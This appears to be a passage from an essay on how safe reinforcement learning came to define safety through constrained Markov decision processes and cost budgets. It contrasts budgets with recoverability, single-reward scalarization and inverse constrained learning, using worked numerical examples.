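Machine learning might also have arrived at budgets without Altman. Engineers had been limiting failures without putting a value on them since the 1960s, and a Lagrange multiplier fits easily into a training method that already maximises a total reward.

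These accounts lead to different expectations. If researchers picked up a habit from the book, those who use the constrained model should be more likely than their colleagues to treat costs as given. If the model is neutral, people with very different ideas of harm should be using it. And if budgets would have caught on without the book, they should have spread when training methods changed, regardless of when the book came out.

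### What the surveys cite Altman for

Three surveys of safe reinforcement learning cite Altman for definitions and technical results, but none cites him for an argument that a budget is the right way to define safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) cites him for the definition of a constrained problem, though the only work of his in its bibliography is a 1992 INRIA report. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) cites the monograph for the model and for Lagrangian methods. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha and colleagues) cites it for the model, the existence of an optimal stationary policy, duality and the linear program.

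Kushwaha and colleagues also write that Altman introduced the constrained model, which dates it more than thirty years too late. In *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021), Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, who work in operations research, trace the theory back to Derman and Klein. They cite Altman's book too, but their examples are about networks. In one, an audio application tries to minimise its losses while keeping its delay under a bound that the users choose. The same mathematics therefore supports two literatures with different cost functions, as one would expect of a neutral tool.

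The book remains a standard reference. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) cites it alongside Borkar's algorithm and García and Fernández's survey. Citations show that researchers use the book, but not how they would have defined safety without it. A habit can also spread through a definition without anyone citing it.

Papers in this literature often assume that the cost is known. Wachi, Shen and Sui define the permitted policies by a "given constraint tuple", which contains the cost function and its threshold. In a diagram in Kushwaha and colleagues' survey, the environment sends the agent a reward and a set of costs. The assumption even appears in machine ethics, where *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a constraint function that indicates to the agent whether it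 has violated a constraint. For a moral constraint, determining whether the agent has violated it may be most of the difficulty.

But reinforcement learning without constraints also assumes that the reward is given. A cost is a second number of the same kind, so researchers who were used to a given reward did not need Altman's book to expect a given cost. If the habit of treating these numbers as given came from operations research, it probably came much earlier, with the ordinary Markov decision process.

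### Why average budgets became popular

Sixteen years after the monograph, budgets were still a small part of research on safe learning. García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores, for example by letting it ask a teacher for help. Constraints were one of four types within the first group. Their overview table lists three sets of authors under constraints. One limited the variance of the reward, and another required the agent to be able to return to its starting point. García and Fernández wrote that the right threshold is hard to choose and that constraint methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

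In 2025, Kushwaha and colleagues called the constrained model the prevalent formalism. They also describe the older classification in terms of that model, and their example of a constrained method is Geibel and Wysotzki's work on error states. García and Fernández had listed that work under weighted sums of reward and risk. Both labels are reasonable, because Geibel and Wysotzki adjusted a weight until the risk met a limit.

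The main developments between the two surveys were the 2017 algorithm CPO and the 2019 benchmark Safety Gym, both designed for neural networks that learn by small adjustments. Wachi, Shen and Sui think budgets became popular partly because an expected total cost has the same structure as an expected total reward. A programmer can therefore use software that learns to predict reward to predict cost as well, and train the agent on the reward minus a weighted cost.

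Other definitions of risk were harder to work with. The worst-case criterion judges a policy by its worst possible outcome. In an example by Heger from 1994, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected reward of 311 and another has 310, leaving out a later reward that is the same for both. The worst outcome is 44 under the first policy and 310 under the second, so most people would give up one unit of average reward for the second. But when Gaskett tested a learning method based on this criterion in a simulated world with cliffs, it was extremely pessimistic. Subtracting the variance of the reward from its average penalises unusually high rewards as much as unusually low ones, and the best policy under that criterion is NP-hard to find in general.

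Budgets can also stand in for some of the limits that control engineers already used, such as a cap on the probability that a system ever enters an unsafe state. This probability is never higher than the expected number of steps in unsafe states, as Wachi, Shen and Sui explain, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps guarantees that at most 1 per cent of runs contain any. The budget may be much stricter than necessary, because if an unsafe run typically has 50 unsafe steps, the budget allows only one such run in 5,000.

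The timing and the technical advantages both suggest that budgets spread mainly because they suited the way researchers trained neural networks. Altman's work may still have helped them spread faster, since CPO and Safety Gym could adopt a finished theory and call it standard, but there is no way to measure how much difference the book made.

### Safety as the ability to get home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) started from a different idea of safety: an agent should avoid situations it cannot get back from, as a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift back up. Most exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually recover from any mistake, but a crashed helicopter cannot take off again.

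Their definition requires a home state and a safety level δ. A policy is δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the robot at a random moment, some return policy would get it home with probability at least δ. The designer doesn't have to label states as dangerous or assign a cost to damage, but does need to model how the robot moves and specify how uncertain that model is.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of safe states would not be enough, because safety also depends on how often the robot visits them. For example, suppose each trip across a patch of ice carries a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck for good. A robot with a safety level of 0.8 can cross twice, which leaves an 81 per cent chance of still being able to get home, but not three times, which would leave a 73 per cent chance. Knowing that a way back exists is also not enough. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left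 or straight ahead, and a wrong turn is irreversible, the robot has only an even chance of getting home.

They could not use their definition directly, because it is NP-hard in general to decide whether any δ-safe policy exists. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition and works in two steps. It first solves an ordinary Markov decision process to find v(x), a cautious estimate of the probability of getting home from state x. It then looks for the policy that explores most, subject to

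(1 − β) E[ v(x₁) + β v(x₂) + β² v(x₃) + … ] ≥ δ

with a further deduction for uncertainty about the terrain. Here β is the chance that the robot continues for another step before the recall. This is a constrained Markov decision process in which the cost of being in state x is 1 − v(x), the estimated chance of not getting home, and the budget is 1 − δ. Moldovan and Abbeel cite Altman's monograph only for methods of solving it.

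The paper is good evidence that the model can be used with very different ideas of safety, since the cost here is calculated from the robot's own possible movements. But the model was not completely neutral, because Moldovan and Abbeel had to change their condition to fit it. The resulting policies also chose randomly among actions, which sometimes made the robot wander, so they had the robot take the safest of those actions instead.

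They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real area of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy (uncertainty) of its map.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
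|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned its return using only the average of the possible terrains did equally badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. A moderate constraint helped the rover explore, although safety and exploration usually compete.

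Recoverability covers only harm that stops the robot from returning, so a rover that wrecks another machine and then drives home still meets the definition. The definition is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can take back dangerous instructions once someone has read them.

Budgets are the most common definition of safety in this field, but researchers still use others. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which cites Moldovan and Abbeel, concerns regions that a controller can keep a system inside with a given probability. *RECREG* (2026) combines a recovery policy with shielding, in which a separate mechanism overrides unsafe actions. The safety chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers shields as well as budgets and includes a section on when not to use constrained methods.

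### Could a single reward do the same job?

In the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári argues against Richard Sutton's hypothesis that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If the hypothesis is right, budgets are only a convenience, because a designer could always build the safety requirement into the reward. The theorems Szepesvári uses come mostly from Altman's book.

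Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and only the next step counts. Each action has a reward and a safety score, and the average safety score must be at least zero.

| Action | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the system starts on the left 80 per cent of the time. If it always moves, the average safety score is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, the limit holds but the average reward is only 0.2. The best policy is to move a quarter of the time, which brings the safety score to exactly zero and doubles the reward to 0.4.

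Adding λ times the safety score combines the two columns into a single reward. Moving from the left is then worth 1 − λ and staying there is worth 0. As with the penalty for a failure on the three-state machine, every policy is equally good at the critical value, here λ = 1, and no fixed weight makes moving a quarter of the time the only best policy. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight would be enough.

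A designer can choose a high λ to get a safe policy that never moves, but that policy earns only half of the achievable reward in this example. Szepesvári notes that the loss from ruling out random choices can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies.

A better reply is that the weight λ can be adjusted repeatedly, as multiplier methods do, so that the agent has a single combined reward to maximise at any moment. Szepesvári accepts that this restores much of the value of single-reward methods, provided they improve the policy in small steps. The agent still needs to track the reward and the safety score separately, because adjusting λ requires knowing whether the limit is met.

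Szepesvári adds that the policy should change more slowly than the multiplier. In Borkar's algorithm and most later ones, the multiplier changes more slowly. When Szepesvári simulated a one-state problem this way, the policy swung between its extremes without settling, like the machine owner who kept switching between two replacement rules.

### Inferring the limit from what experts do

A constraint and a penalty can also produce the same behaviour in one place and different behaviour in another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two routes to a goal. The shorter route is worth 10 but passes through a certain spot, while the longer one avoids it and is worth 9. Experts always take the longer route. Their choice fits either a ban on the spot or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which would reduce the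 value of the shorter route to 8.5. If the longer route is worth only 8 somewhere else, an agent that has learned the ban will still take it, but one that has learned the penalty will go through the spot.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such bans from experts' behaviour. Liu and colleagues keep the constrained Markov decision process but infer its cost function instead of assuming it is known. They point out that constraints in real tasks are often unknown and hard to write down, such as the safe distance between cars merging on a highway, which depends on speed, traffic and weather.

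The algorithm finds the best policy under the constraints inferred so far and compares it with the experts' behaviour. If the policy earns high reward somewhere the experts avoided, the algorithm adds a constraint there. It repeats this until the policy matches their behaviour.

One common method assumes that experts choose a permitted route with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Without a constraint, they would choose the longer route above with probability

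e⁹ / (e⁹ + e¹⁰) = 0.27

One expert taking the longer route is therefore weak evidence of a ban. If ten experts did so independently, the probability without a ban would be about two in a million, so a ban would be a much better explanation. The method must also favour small sets of bans, because a ban on every place the experts did not visit would fit the data perfectly.

Even with unlimited data, several different constraints can explain the same behaviour. If the experts never had a reason to enter a room, their behaviour doesn't show whether it is dangerous, and a method that favours small sets of bans will treat it as safe. Most of these methods also assume that the reward is known. If the experts took a longer route because they liked the view, the algorithm would wrongly infer that the shorter route is dangerous. If the experts all share a dangerous habit, the algorithm will treat it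 as permitted.

When the constraint is a budget that experts may partly use up, an observer cannot infer the units of cost from their behaviour, because doubling every cost and the budget while halving the Lagrange multiplier leaves the best policy unchanged. A delay limit avoids this problem because delay is measured in milliseconds.
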